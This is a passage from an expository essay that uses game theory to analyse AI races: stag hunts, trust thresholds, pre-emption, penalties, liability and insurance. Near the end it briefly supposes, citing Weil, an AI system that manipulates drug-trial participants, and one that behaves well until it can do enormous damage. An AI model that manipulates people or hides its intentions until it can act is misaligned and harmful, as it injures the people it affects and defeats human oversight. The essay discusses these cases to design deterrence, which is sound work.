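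Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables support their conclusion less well than their arguments do. Lowering the payoff of mutual racing leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, since a player whose rival holds back still gets 4 by racing instead of 3. In the last table, racing and restraint give that player the same payoff, but racing is still better if the rival races, so the game is on the border of a stag hunt without being one. But the tables apply the risks only when both players race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Taking 1 off the lone racer's payoff as well would give that player 2 for racing and 3 for restraint, which would make the game a stag hunt.

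### What haste adds to the danger

Slowing down is only worthwhile if speed itself makes AI more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason why it would. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before the next one replaces it. They therefore know less about safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

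Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down AI slows down safety research too. There is probably a good deal of truth in this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many of the necessary precautions are social, and better models don't much shorten the time legislatures need to pass laws or rival governments need to negotiate. Much technical safety work also consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a test goes badly.

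Katzke and Futerman add the danger of war. A nuclear-armed country might attack a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished if superintelligence would make that country's nuclear deterrent useless. Keeping the project secret would stop rivals from copying it and keeping up, but would also give them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve so abruptly that nobody else can catch up, and that methods of control are most likely to fail during such a leap.

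Their third danger is that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have as much of an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might then end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. In the RAND model, this would lower *A*, the value of coming first, while war and loss of control would raise *c*. Each change makes a stag hunt more likely.

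The threat of attack could also worsen the rivalry. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Only cumulative existential and systemic risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, create conditions in which the two countries might cooperate.

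Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of pre-emptive attack as a reason for restraint, while in Root's model it intensifies competition. Both could be right, because a country that expects an attack only if it races has a reason to hold back, while one that expects an attack anyway, or thinks it could gain by striking first, has a reason to hurry. Shared dangers such as loss of control are a firmer basis for cooperation, because no country can escape them by moving first.

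### Must a careful player race against a racer?

In both the RAND model and Papenhausen's, a player whose rival races should race too, because a second racer does not increase the danger. Under other assumptions, the player's best choice is different.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs 1 and a player with more weapons takes 10 from the other. She then supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. A lone builder now expects −1 and its rival −10. Two builders expect −6 each, and two players who abstain get 0 each. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does.

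Depending on the probability of disaster, the same payoffs produce three different games. Below 45 per cent, building is always the better choice and the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45 and 90 per cent, they are in a stag hunt. Above 90 per cent, neither wants to build even if the other does. A player who abstains while its rival builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster, and building is too unlikely to prevent that loss to justify its cost of 1. Grace compares this to the way people everywhere avoid eating sand without needing a treaty, because they understand what it would be like. The numbers are invented, as Grace says, and the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI.

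A commenter suggested to Papenhausen a similar game in which any attack destroys everyone. In Papenhausen's model, only the winner can cause doom, so abstaining is always best only if doom is certain. Papenhausen accepts that this changes if the loser's AI is dangerous too. If *W* is again 10 and *D* is 90, and each AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing doom, then the chance of doom when both sides build is 36 per cent and each side expects −32.4. A side that abstains while its rival builds faces a 20 per cent chance of doom and expects −26, so it does better by abstaining.

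The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might destroy the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recount that Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but they don't expect governments to be so selfless. In one of their examples, the United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it builds one. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 per cent, it would hold back.

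A careful player may also be able to make its rival's AI safer. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between speed and safety, and lets part of each player's safety work benefit the other. In one example, a player's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though the rival is putting everything into speed, the player then has no chance of winning, and the risk of doom from an unaligned AI is only 7 per cent. This is because half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's AI, and the player would rather lose to a safer AI than win with a more dangerous one.

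The same could happen in the RAND model, but the research would have to be very effective. A player that stays safe against a racer gives up 16. If the shared harm is 20, its research would have to reduce the harm from the rival's project to below 4 to make up for this, whereas if the shared harm were 50, a reduction to below 34 would be enough. The argument is strongest when the danger is large and the rival is willing to use the research.

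Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they did not believe that an all-out race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They warned that a country that starts racing may bring about the race it feared by persuading its rival to join. This is a serious concern in a stag hunt, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the rival would have raced anyway.

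### If breaking out is easy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", in a passage that Papenhausen quotes. He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind forever. In his view, any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence, would be too easy and too tempting. He added that climate treaties had gone badly even though they ought to be much simpler.

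Grasping how powerful AI could become may not be enough to make leaders cooperate, though people who campaign for a treaty often assume it is. A leader who decides that superintelligence matters ten times as much as they had thought may multiply both *W* and *D* by ten, which leaves the threshold unchanged. To move a leader from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, campaigners have to show that disaster is more likely than the leader believed, or worse relative to the prize.

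Easy breakout defeats a treaty between leaders who think the danger is modest, but not between leaders who think doom is likely enough or bad enough to put them above Papenhausen's threshold. In the RAND model, easy breakout leaves a safe country with almost no chance of beating a racer. If *x* falls from 0.3 to 0, the racing gain rises from 16 to 40. With a shared harm of 20, a lone racer then gets 80, compared with 60 for mutual caution, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The shared harm would have to be above 40 to keep them out of it. Papenhausen's threshold already allows for the easiest possible breakout, because in that model a side that builds alone always wins.

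The comparison with climate change is weaker, because each country suffers only a small part of the damage from its own emissions and so has little selfish reason to cut them. A country that lost control of a superintelligence would be among the victims, which gives it a selfish reason to be cautious.

### Players who see different games

Some leaders will think the danger is too small to worry about. Papenhausen concedes that anyone whose estimates fall below the threshold does face a prisoner's dilemma. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Expert opinion is close to that figure. According to Grace, the median machine learning researcher in surveys up to 2022 put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent.

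Two countries can therefore find themselves in different games. Disagreement about the danger can have this effect, as the earlier example of a worried country and a less worried one showed, but so can disagreement about the prize. Suppose both countries put the shared harm at 20. The first values reaching AGI first at 100, as before. The second expects the winner to dominate the world for longer, and values it at 130. Its racing gain is 0.2 × (130 − 20) = 22, which is just more than the harm. With the first country's payoff listed first, the table is:

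| | The second country plays safe | The second country races |
|---|---|---|
| **The first country plays safe** | 60, 75 | 24, 77 |
| **The first country races** | 56, 33 | 40, 55 |

The second country is in a prisoner's dilemma. It gets 77 instead of 75 by racing against a safe rival, and 55 instead of 33 by racing against a racer. The first country is in a stag hunt and would play safe if the second did. But it can see that the second will race, so it races too, and they end up with 40 and 55 instead of the 60 and 75 they would get if both played safe. The second country loses 20 this way, and it never gets the extra 2 from racing against a safe rival because the first country races as well.

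Convincing the first country that AI is even more dangerous would change nothing here. But if the second country came to believe that the harm was 23 instead of 20, both would be in a stag hunt. A lower estimate of the prize could have the same effect. Abraham and colleagues mention a harder case, in which one country can shift more of the risk onto others. Better information about the danger might not change that country's mind, because it would correctly expect others to suffer most of the harm.

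Governments also have to guess which game their rivals think they are in. In a speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but Papenhausen admits that an outsider can't easily tell how much this means. If the American government took the remark for mere diplomacy, it might race even though China would have been willing to hold back.

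## How a safe equilibrium can still collapse

Two governments can both know that they are in a stag hunt and still race, if each doubts the other enough.

### How much trust caution needs

In the RAND table, racing improves a player's payoff by *g* − *c* against a safe rival and by the whole of *g* against a racer. If a player trusts its rival to play safe with probability *m*, racing therefore beats safe play on average by:

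*m*(*g* − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*g* = *g* − *mc*

Caution is a best reply only if *m* is at least *g*/*c*.

With *g* at 16 and *c* at 20, a player needs trust of 0.8 to play safe. A player that is 70 per cent sure its rival will play safe expects 49.2 from playing safe and 51.2 from racing, so it races, although it would prefer both to stay safe. If *c* is 40, the threshold falls to 0.4 and the same player stays safe.

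The formula also covers the prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 10, the threshold is 1.6, so no amount of trust is enough, because a probability cannot exceed 1. When *c* is 17, the game is barely a stag hunt, and a player must be 94 per cent sure that its rival will be cautious. Convincing two governments that the harm slightly exceeds the gain from racing therefore achieves very little unless they also trust each other almost completely.

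Doubts about how a rival sees the danger limit how far a government can trust it. Suppose each government thinks there is a one in four chance that the other puts the harm below 16. A government that puts the harm that low would certainly race, so neither's trust in the other can exceed 0.75. That is too little trust if both actually put the harm at 20, so both will race. The same doubt would not by itself cause a race if both put the harm at 40.

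A government also has to consider how far its rival trusts it. When the threshold is 0.8, a rumour that lowers the rival's trust from 0.85 to 0.75 will make the rival race. A government that hears about the rumour should expect this and race as well, even if it knows the rumour is false. Trust plays a similar role in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race over time, where every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is too low.

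### Risk dominance

In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its choice is the best reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. Setting *m* to one half in the formula shows that mutual caution is risk-dominant only if *c* is more than 2*g*, which is 32 in the running example. When *c* is 20, mutual racing is risk-dominant, even though both players prefer mutual caution.

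The reason is the size of the loss from each kind of mistake. A player that stays safe while its rival races loses 16 by not racing. A player that races while its rival stays safe loses *c* − *g* by racing. When *c* is 20, this second loss is only 4, a quarter of the first, so a player will stay safe only if it thinks the odds are at least four to one that its rival will too. When *c* is 40, the second loss is 24, and racing against a safe rival becomes the worse mistake.

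*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes mutual defection in the stag hunt as risk-dominant without qualification. This is true of Rousseau's hunters with the payoffs given earlier, since each needs to be 75 per cent sure of the other, but not of every stag hunt. Risk dominance is also a better guide to how strangers will act than to how governments will, because governments usually have some evidence about each other. The concept seems most useful as a warning that a race can be a stag hunt and still favour mutual defection.

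### Trusting several developers at once

With more than two developers, each has to trust all the others at once. Suppose that a single racer causes the full harm and that *g* stays at 16 however many developers there are. Keeping *g* fixed is a simplification, because the gain from racing depends on the number of rivals and on how many of them race.

A developer's own caution prevents the harm only if every rival is cautious too. If the developer thinks each rival will play safe with probability *m*, and treats their choices as independent, the chance that all four rivals in a group of five play safe is *m*⁴. Caution is a best reply only if *m*⁴ is at least *g*/*c*. When *c* is 40, *m* must therefore be at least about 0.8, twice the trust the developer would need with a single rival.

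| Number of developers | Trust needed in each rival, *c* = 20 | Trust needed in each rival, *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

One developer that the others distrust can lead them all to race. A company that fully trusts three rivals but gives the fourth only a 30 per cent chance of playing safe will race when *c* is 40. An agreement among most of the leading companies may therefore achieve little if it leaves out the one the others distrust.

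Treating the rivals' choices as independent is probably too pessimistic. Developers that share a regulator, or that usually follow the same market leader, tend to be careful together or race together. In the extreme case, where all the rivals make the same choice, trust of 0.4 is enough however many rivals there are.

The calculation also depends on one racer doing all the damage. Suppose instead that each racer adds an equal share of the harm, which reaches the full 40 only if everybody races. With two developers, each adds 20 by racing, which is more than it gains, so neither races, whatever the other does. With five, each adds only 8, which is less than it gains, so they all race. Trust makes no difference in either case, and the larger group faces a prisoner's dilemma again.

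### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised several times up to May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan argues that even a terrible danger won't be enough to stop countries from racing, even though the trust threshold for restraint falls as the harm grows. Tan's reason is the "cancellation effect": a country whose rival is going to race will suffer any catastrophe whether or not it races too.

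The right-hand column of the RAND table has the same property:

| Shared harm, *c* | Playing safe against a racer | Racing against a racer | Advantage of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 200 | −156 | −140 | 16 |

Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough harm makes mutual caution stable, while Tan finds that the harm has no effect on when countries deploy AGI. The expression *g* − *mc* reconciles the two results because it multiplies the harm, *c*, by trust, *m*. Mutual caution is an equilibrium if each player would stay safe when certain that the other will (*m* = 1), and a large enough *c* ensures this. In Tan's account, the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default, so *m* is 0 and *c* has no effect. When *m* is between 0 and 1, a larger harm deters, but only weakly if trust is low. A country that is 10 per cent sure its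 rival will stay safe does so itself only if the harm is above 160.

How far Tan's conclusion applies therefore depends on whether trust is close to zero. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone a training run is some evidence that it can be higher, although a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race.

### The suicide region

Tan goes further and argues that countries may deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by it. In the model, the first country to deploy is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game then ends. AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *f* of its value. (Tan calls this share *S*, which here already stands for the sucker's payoff.) The expected payoffs are:

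- (1 − *f*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the leader
- *f*π*V* − (1 − π)*D* for the follower

Both lines contain the same disaster term, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*f*)π). But the leader makes a profit only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *f*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Suppose the follower gets nothing, π is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 200. The suicide region then runs from 10 to 60. If AGI is worth 40, the leader expects 32 − 40 − 8 = −16 and the follower expects −40, so each country would rather lead, at a loss, than follow. If *D* doubles to 400, the leader expects −56 and the follower −80. Leading is still better by 24, and the suicide region now stretches from 10 to 110. (Tan's formal statement of this widening subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion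 holds.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive as long as its rival fears retaliation. Only the attacker has to weigh the disaster, so a worse disaster makes an attack less attractive. In an AGI race, holding back doesn't protect a country from a rival's badly made AGI.

The suicide region can exist even if the winner doesn't take nearly everything, as the argument assumes. If the follower gets a quarter of the value in the example with *D* at 200, the region runs from 20 to 80. It disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 45 per cent. But a larger share does delay the race, because AGI has to be worth more before anyone wants to deploy first.

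A more doubtful assumption is that somebody is about to deploy. Tan compares leading with following and leaves the value of waiting to future research. If both countries wait, neither payoff applies. Suppose that waiting together is worth 0 and that, if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader. With *V* at 40 and *D* at 200, a country's payoffs are:

| | The rival waits | The rival deploys |
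|---|---|---|
| **The country waits** | 0 | −40 |
| **The country deploys** | −16 | −28 |

This is a stag hunt, in which a country should wait if it is more than about 43 per cent sure that its rival will wait too. If *D* doubles, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent. A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, as Tan says, but it also makes restraint easier within that region.

If the value of AGI keeps rising, it will eventually pass 60, and both countries will then want to deploy first. A country that foresees this will want to move slightly earlier, and its rival will want to move earlier still. This continues until restraint fails as early as the point where leading became better than following.

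The unravelling depends on deployment being a single act that nobody can reverse or respond to. A developer can usually slow down again after speeding up, and its rivals can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and resume at any time, and find that a high enough risk rules out racing as an equilibrium, leaving pacing. Tan's assumption fits best if one system could decide the race within days of its release.

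### When waiting makes disaster less likely

The harm cancels completely only if a country's restraint does nothing to reduce it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe, and a state that pauses can still win. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

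In a contest between two equally capable states, where the loser gets nothing and speed matters a lot, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of winning safely if both race. If one pauses while the other races, its chance falls to about 18 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the careful state might win. Under the model's formulas, pausing is the better choice even against a racer if catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and nine times as bad, the states are in a stag hunt, and below 1.6 both race.

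A reduction of three percentage points matters a great deal to a state that regards catastrophe as hundreds of times worse than losing. But the result is fragile because, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. A careful winner would prevent catastrophe only if it could also stop a reckless loser from doing this. Otherwise, much of the cancellation would return.

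### Would a smaller disaster stop the race?

Tan predicts that a serious but survivable accident would not stop the race, though many people expect one to make countries cooperate. Tan's examples of such "warning shots" are a trading system that sets off a financial crash, a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and terrorists who use a freely available model to make a new pathogen. These events might convince both countries that *D* is larger, but *D* cancels. They would help only if they changed the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose liability or to share the prize.

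A warning shot could even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a country gives its own AI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. In the example with *V* at 40 and *D* at 200, the advantage of leading rises from 24 to 44. Doubling *D* raises it to 64. This country would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to stop its rival from doing so. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified joining the race.

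But an accident can teach people that disaster is more likely than they thought, as well as how bad it would be. In Tan's model, a country gains nothing from leading if it can't control the AGI it has built, so a lower probability of control (π) raises the value that AGI must have before any country wants to deploy first. In the example, this value rises from 10 to 80 if π falls from 0.8 to 0.1. A smaller change has much less effect, since halving π to 0.4 raises the value only to 20.

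A public accident could also increase trust, because each government would know that the other had been frightened too. In the RAND model, a player with trust of 0.5 races when *c* is 20 and stays safe when *c* is 40, so an accident that doubled its estimate of the harm would be enough to stop it racing. With trust of 0.2, it would race in both cases. Tan's prediction is therefore most convincing for rivals that already distrust each other. They might also respond to an accident by blaming one another.

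### Knowing how strong a rival is

Countries that distrust each other might want to know how far ahead or behind they are, but this knowledge can either calm a race or make it more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding luck to the model from *Racing to the precipice*. A state's performance is still its capability minus its precautions, but the better performer no longer always wins. How often it wins depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, written δ here because the paper's letter for it, *m*, already stands for trust. A state that leads by Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δΔ)). A lead of 0.1 gives it a 52 per cent chance of winning when δ is 1, 65 per cent when δ is 6, and 99 per cent when δ is 50.

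Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state then improves its odds more by dropping a small precaution. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give a similar result. If their measure of technological uncertainty doubles, an evenly matched state will pause against a racer once catastrophe is about twice as bad as winning is good, rather than nine times as bad.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare states that know only their own capability with states that also know their rival's. As in *Racing to the precipice*, weak states are the main danger when each state knows only its own capability, and closely matched states are the main danger when both capabilities are public. States that can see a wide gap between them compete less. In one worked example with strong enmity, making capabilities public is safer when δ is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As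 luck matters more, close rivals quickly restore their precautions, while weak states that don't know their rival's capability change their behaviour slowly.

They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 to its 40. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months later.

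The missile case only partly supports the argument. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead. Fear of being behind may have started the build-up, but it can't explain why the build-up continued.

A wide gap doesn't always make the weaker side cautious either. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose one state would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both raced or both paused, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader does best to pause, even if its rival races. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it races despite the risk of catastrophe.

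Tan expects the effect of openness to change as the race goes on. Reliable monitoring would let a leader take its time while its rival was years from deployment. Near the end, a laggard that could see its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

If American developers are as close together as Amodei estimates, publishing the exact abilities of their unreleased models could be dangerous, at least if a small lead is likely to decide the race. But confirming that a rival has kept to its precautions raises trust directly, and it need not reveal how close the rival is to winning.

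## How large a penalty must be

A penalty makes racing less attractive whatever a rival does, so it can make up for a lack of trust. Let *k* be the expected penalty, meaning the average loss from punishment for a country that races, allowing for the chance that it escapes punishment. In the RAND model, *k* is subtracted from every payoff for racing. The shared harm is again 10, so the two countries start in a prisoner's dilemma.

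### Two thresholds

Without a penalty, the payoffs are:

| | The rival plays safe | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The player plays safe** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **The player races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

With an expected penalty of 10, they become:

| | The rival plays safe | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The player plays safe** | 60, 60 | 34, 56 |
| **The player races** | 56, 34 | 40, 40 |

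If its rival plays safe, a country now gets 60 by playing safe and 56 by racing, so mutual caution has become an equilibrium. If its rival races, the country still does better by racing, which gets it 40 instead of 34. Mutual racing is therefore also an equilibrium, and the game is now a stag hunt.

In general, racing improves a player's payoff by *g* − *c* − *k* against a safe rival and by *g* − *k* against a racer. Two thresholds follow:

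- If *k* > *g* − *c*, mutual caution is an equilibrium. In the example, this takes a penalty above 6.
- If *k* > *g*, caution is the dominant strategy and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. This takes a penalty above 16.

Between the thresholds, caution still depends on trust. A player should play safe if it trusts its rival with a probability of at least (*g* − *k*)/*c*:

| Expected penalty, *k* | Trust needed |
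|---|---|
| 0 | No amount is enough |
| 6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0 |

A penalty just above 6 therefore achieves very little unless each player is almost certain that the other will play safe. Above 11, mutual caution is risk-dominant, so a player will play safe even if it thinks its rival is equally likely to race or play safe.

A worse catastrophe lowers the penalty needed to make mutual caution an equilibrium, but not the penalty needed to make caution dominant. If the shared harm rises from 10 to 14, a penalty above 2 is enough for the first, but the second still takes a penalty above 16, because a player facing a racer bears the same harm whether or not it races too.

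With more developers, mutual caution requires more trust or a larger penalty. If there are five developers, a single racer causes the full harm and *g* is still 16, a penalty of 10 requires each developer to be about 88 per cent sure that each rival will be cautious. A penalty of 15 lowers this to 56 per cent. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example with three players, who sign contracts before the game promising to pay the others if they defect. Each player gets 7 if all cooperate, and a lone defector gets 8, so any payment above 1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Ruling out mutual defection requires further conditions.

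A penalty that is too small to stop the race can also leave everyone worse off. In the second table, two countries that distrust each other both race and get 40 each instead of the 50 they would get without the penalty. This loss disappears if a country that races pays the fine to its rival. Two racers then pay each other and end up with 50 each, while a safe country gets 44 instead of 34 if its rival races. The thresholds stay at 6 and 16.

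### Detection and false alarms

Nobody catches every offender. If an inspector detects racing with probability *d* and the nominal penalty is *K*, the expected penalty is *dK*. The inspector may also accuse a safe player by mistake, with probability *e*. (In *Racing to the precipice*, *e* stood for enmity.) A safe player then expects to pay *eK*, so only the difference between the two amounts deters racing. Mutual caution is an equilibrium if:

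(*d* − *e*)*K* > *g* − *c*

For caution to be dominant, (*d* − *e*)*K* has to exceed *g*. In the example, *K* must be above these values:

| Detection rate, *d* | False-alarm rate, *e* | For mutual caution to be an equilibrium | For caution to be dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 26.7 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 120 | 320 |

A government could in principle make up for poor detection by raising the fine, but careful countries would then lose more to false alarms. In the last row, a careful country loses an average of 24 to a fine of 120, which reduces the value of mutual caution from 60 to 36. Both countries would prefer an unpunished race at 50 each, so neither would agree to the scheme. If neither country receives the fines, an acceptable penalty exists only when *e*/*d* is below *c*/*g*, which is 0.625 here. Better inspection is therefore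 valuable beyond the saving in fines, because it can bring *e*/*d* below this limit.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) contains a similar result about customers who misreport their risks to an insurer. The penalty has to deter whoever gains most from lying relative to the chance of being caught. As that chance approaches zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit, and the insurer must either improve its checks or accept a risk that no financial penalty can cover.

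A developer that would gain 10 by racing and faces an 80 per cent chance of detection is deterred only by a fine above 12.5. One that would gain only 6 but faces a 25 per cent chance is deterred only by a fine above 24. If a single fine covers many AI developers, its size may therefore depend more on the developer that is best at hiding than on the one with the most to gain.

### When punishment comes too late

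A country that wins the race to AGI may become too powerful for anyone to punish. In the example, a lone racer wins 70 per cent of the time, so it can be punished only in the other 30 per cent. With detection at 0.8 and no false alarms, mutual caution is an equilibrium only if 0.8 × 0.3 × *K* exceeds 6, so *K* must be more than 25 instead of 7.5. For caution to be dominant, the penalty must exceed 40, because a country that races against another racer escapes punishment half the time.

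The penalty must be much larger when breakout is easy. If a safe player's chance of beating a racer falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the gain from racing doubles to 32 and a lone racer can be punished only one time in ten, so *K* must exceed 275.

The loser may also be unable to pay a fine of 25, since it may have only the 20 that second place is worth. Even with perfect detection, the fine would have to be above 20, which would still be more than it had. At a detection rate of 0.8, a deposit of slightly more than 7.5 would be enough if an outside body held it from the start and seized it as soon as it detected racing.

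In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies how timing affects an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. In the paper's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival never responds. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and the cheating country gets 1.0, as in an open race. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than pausing when the chance of being caught in time is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

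This is encouraging, since inspectors would not have to be nearly perfect. But a country that did cheat would go undetected 68 per cent of the time at this detection rate, and a government worried about a reckless or badly informed rival would want a much higher one.

Inspectors also have less and less time to catch a cheat. At the start of the pause, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. Both countries keep acquiring computer chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors then have to work about twice as intensively to have the same chance of catching it in time. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the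 agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking the leader temporarily is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final stage of AI development first. Still, the general point seems sound. A penalty that deters racing at the start of an agreement may stop deterring it later, even if nobody has broken the rules and the gap between the countries looks the same.

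### Making developers pay for harm

A government can penalise the harm that racing causes instead of the racing itself. If a lone racer in the example had to compensate its rival in full, its expected penalty would be 10, which is enough to make mutual caution an equilibrium. If it also had to compensate people outside the two countries, the penalty could exceed 16, which would make caution the dominant strategy.

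An expected harm of 10 could mean a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that causes 1,000 in harm. If a developer that races owns only 200, it can pay only 200 after the disaster, so its expected penalty is 2. Liability makes mutual caution an equilibrium only if the expected penalty exceeds 6, so the developer would have to own more than 600. A fine of 8 for racing, with an 80 per cent chance of detection, has an expected penalty of 6.4, so it deters this developer more than liability does.

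American law usually doesn't compensate victims fully, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* To win a negligence claim, victims must prove that a developer failed to take an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that performs the standard tests is unlikely to be liable if somebody bypasses its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil would instead apply strict liability, as the law does to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. The developer would then pay for the harm however careful it had been.

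Strict liability does not help if the developer is bankrupt or the courts have stopped working, and nobody can sue over human extinction. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. A court would make the developer pay for their injuries and for the risk the developer took that a similar system would wait for a better opportunity and do something far worse.

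This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose the running example has ten near misses for every catastrophe, so that racing brings a 10 per cent chance of a near miss. Damages of 200 for a near miss then add 20 to the expected penalty, which is more than enough. With one near miss for every catastrophe, the same damages add only 2, and the total expected penalty of 4 is too low. Weil makes the same point with larger numbers. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they can cover only ten times that loss.

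The most worrying case is an AI system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. Judges would also have to estimate how much worse a near miss could have been. If they often overestimated this, a careful but unlucky developer would pay almost as much as a reckless one.

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that developers may move to countries with weaker laws, and that lawsuits do little to deter a government whose officials answer to voters. Liability therefore suits a race between companies in one country much better than a race between states, where the likely penalty is retaliation.

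### Insurance and deposits

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before any harm occurred. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the running example, if an insurer could distinguish racing from caution, it would only have to charge a racing developer 6 more than a cautious one to make mutual caution an equilibrium. The developer would pay this every time it raced, whether or not a catastrophe or a court judgment followed.

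Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the developer no longer bears the full cost of an accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers can outweigh this effect by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the leading developers own jointly. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurance company of its own.

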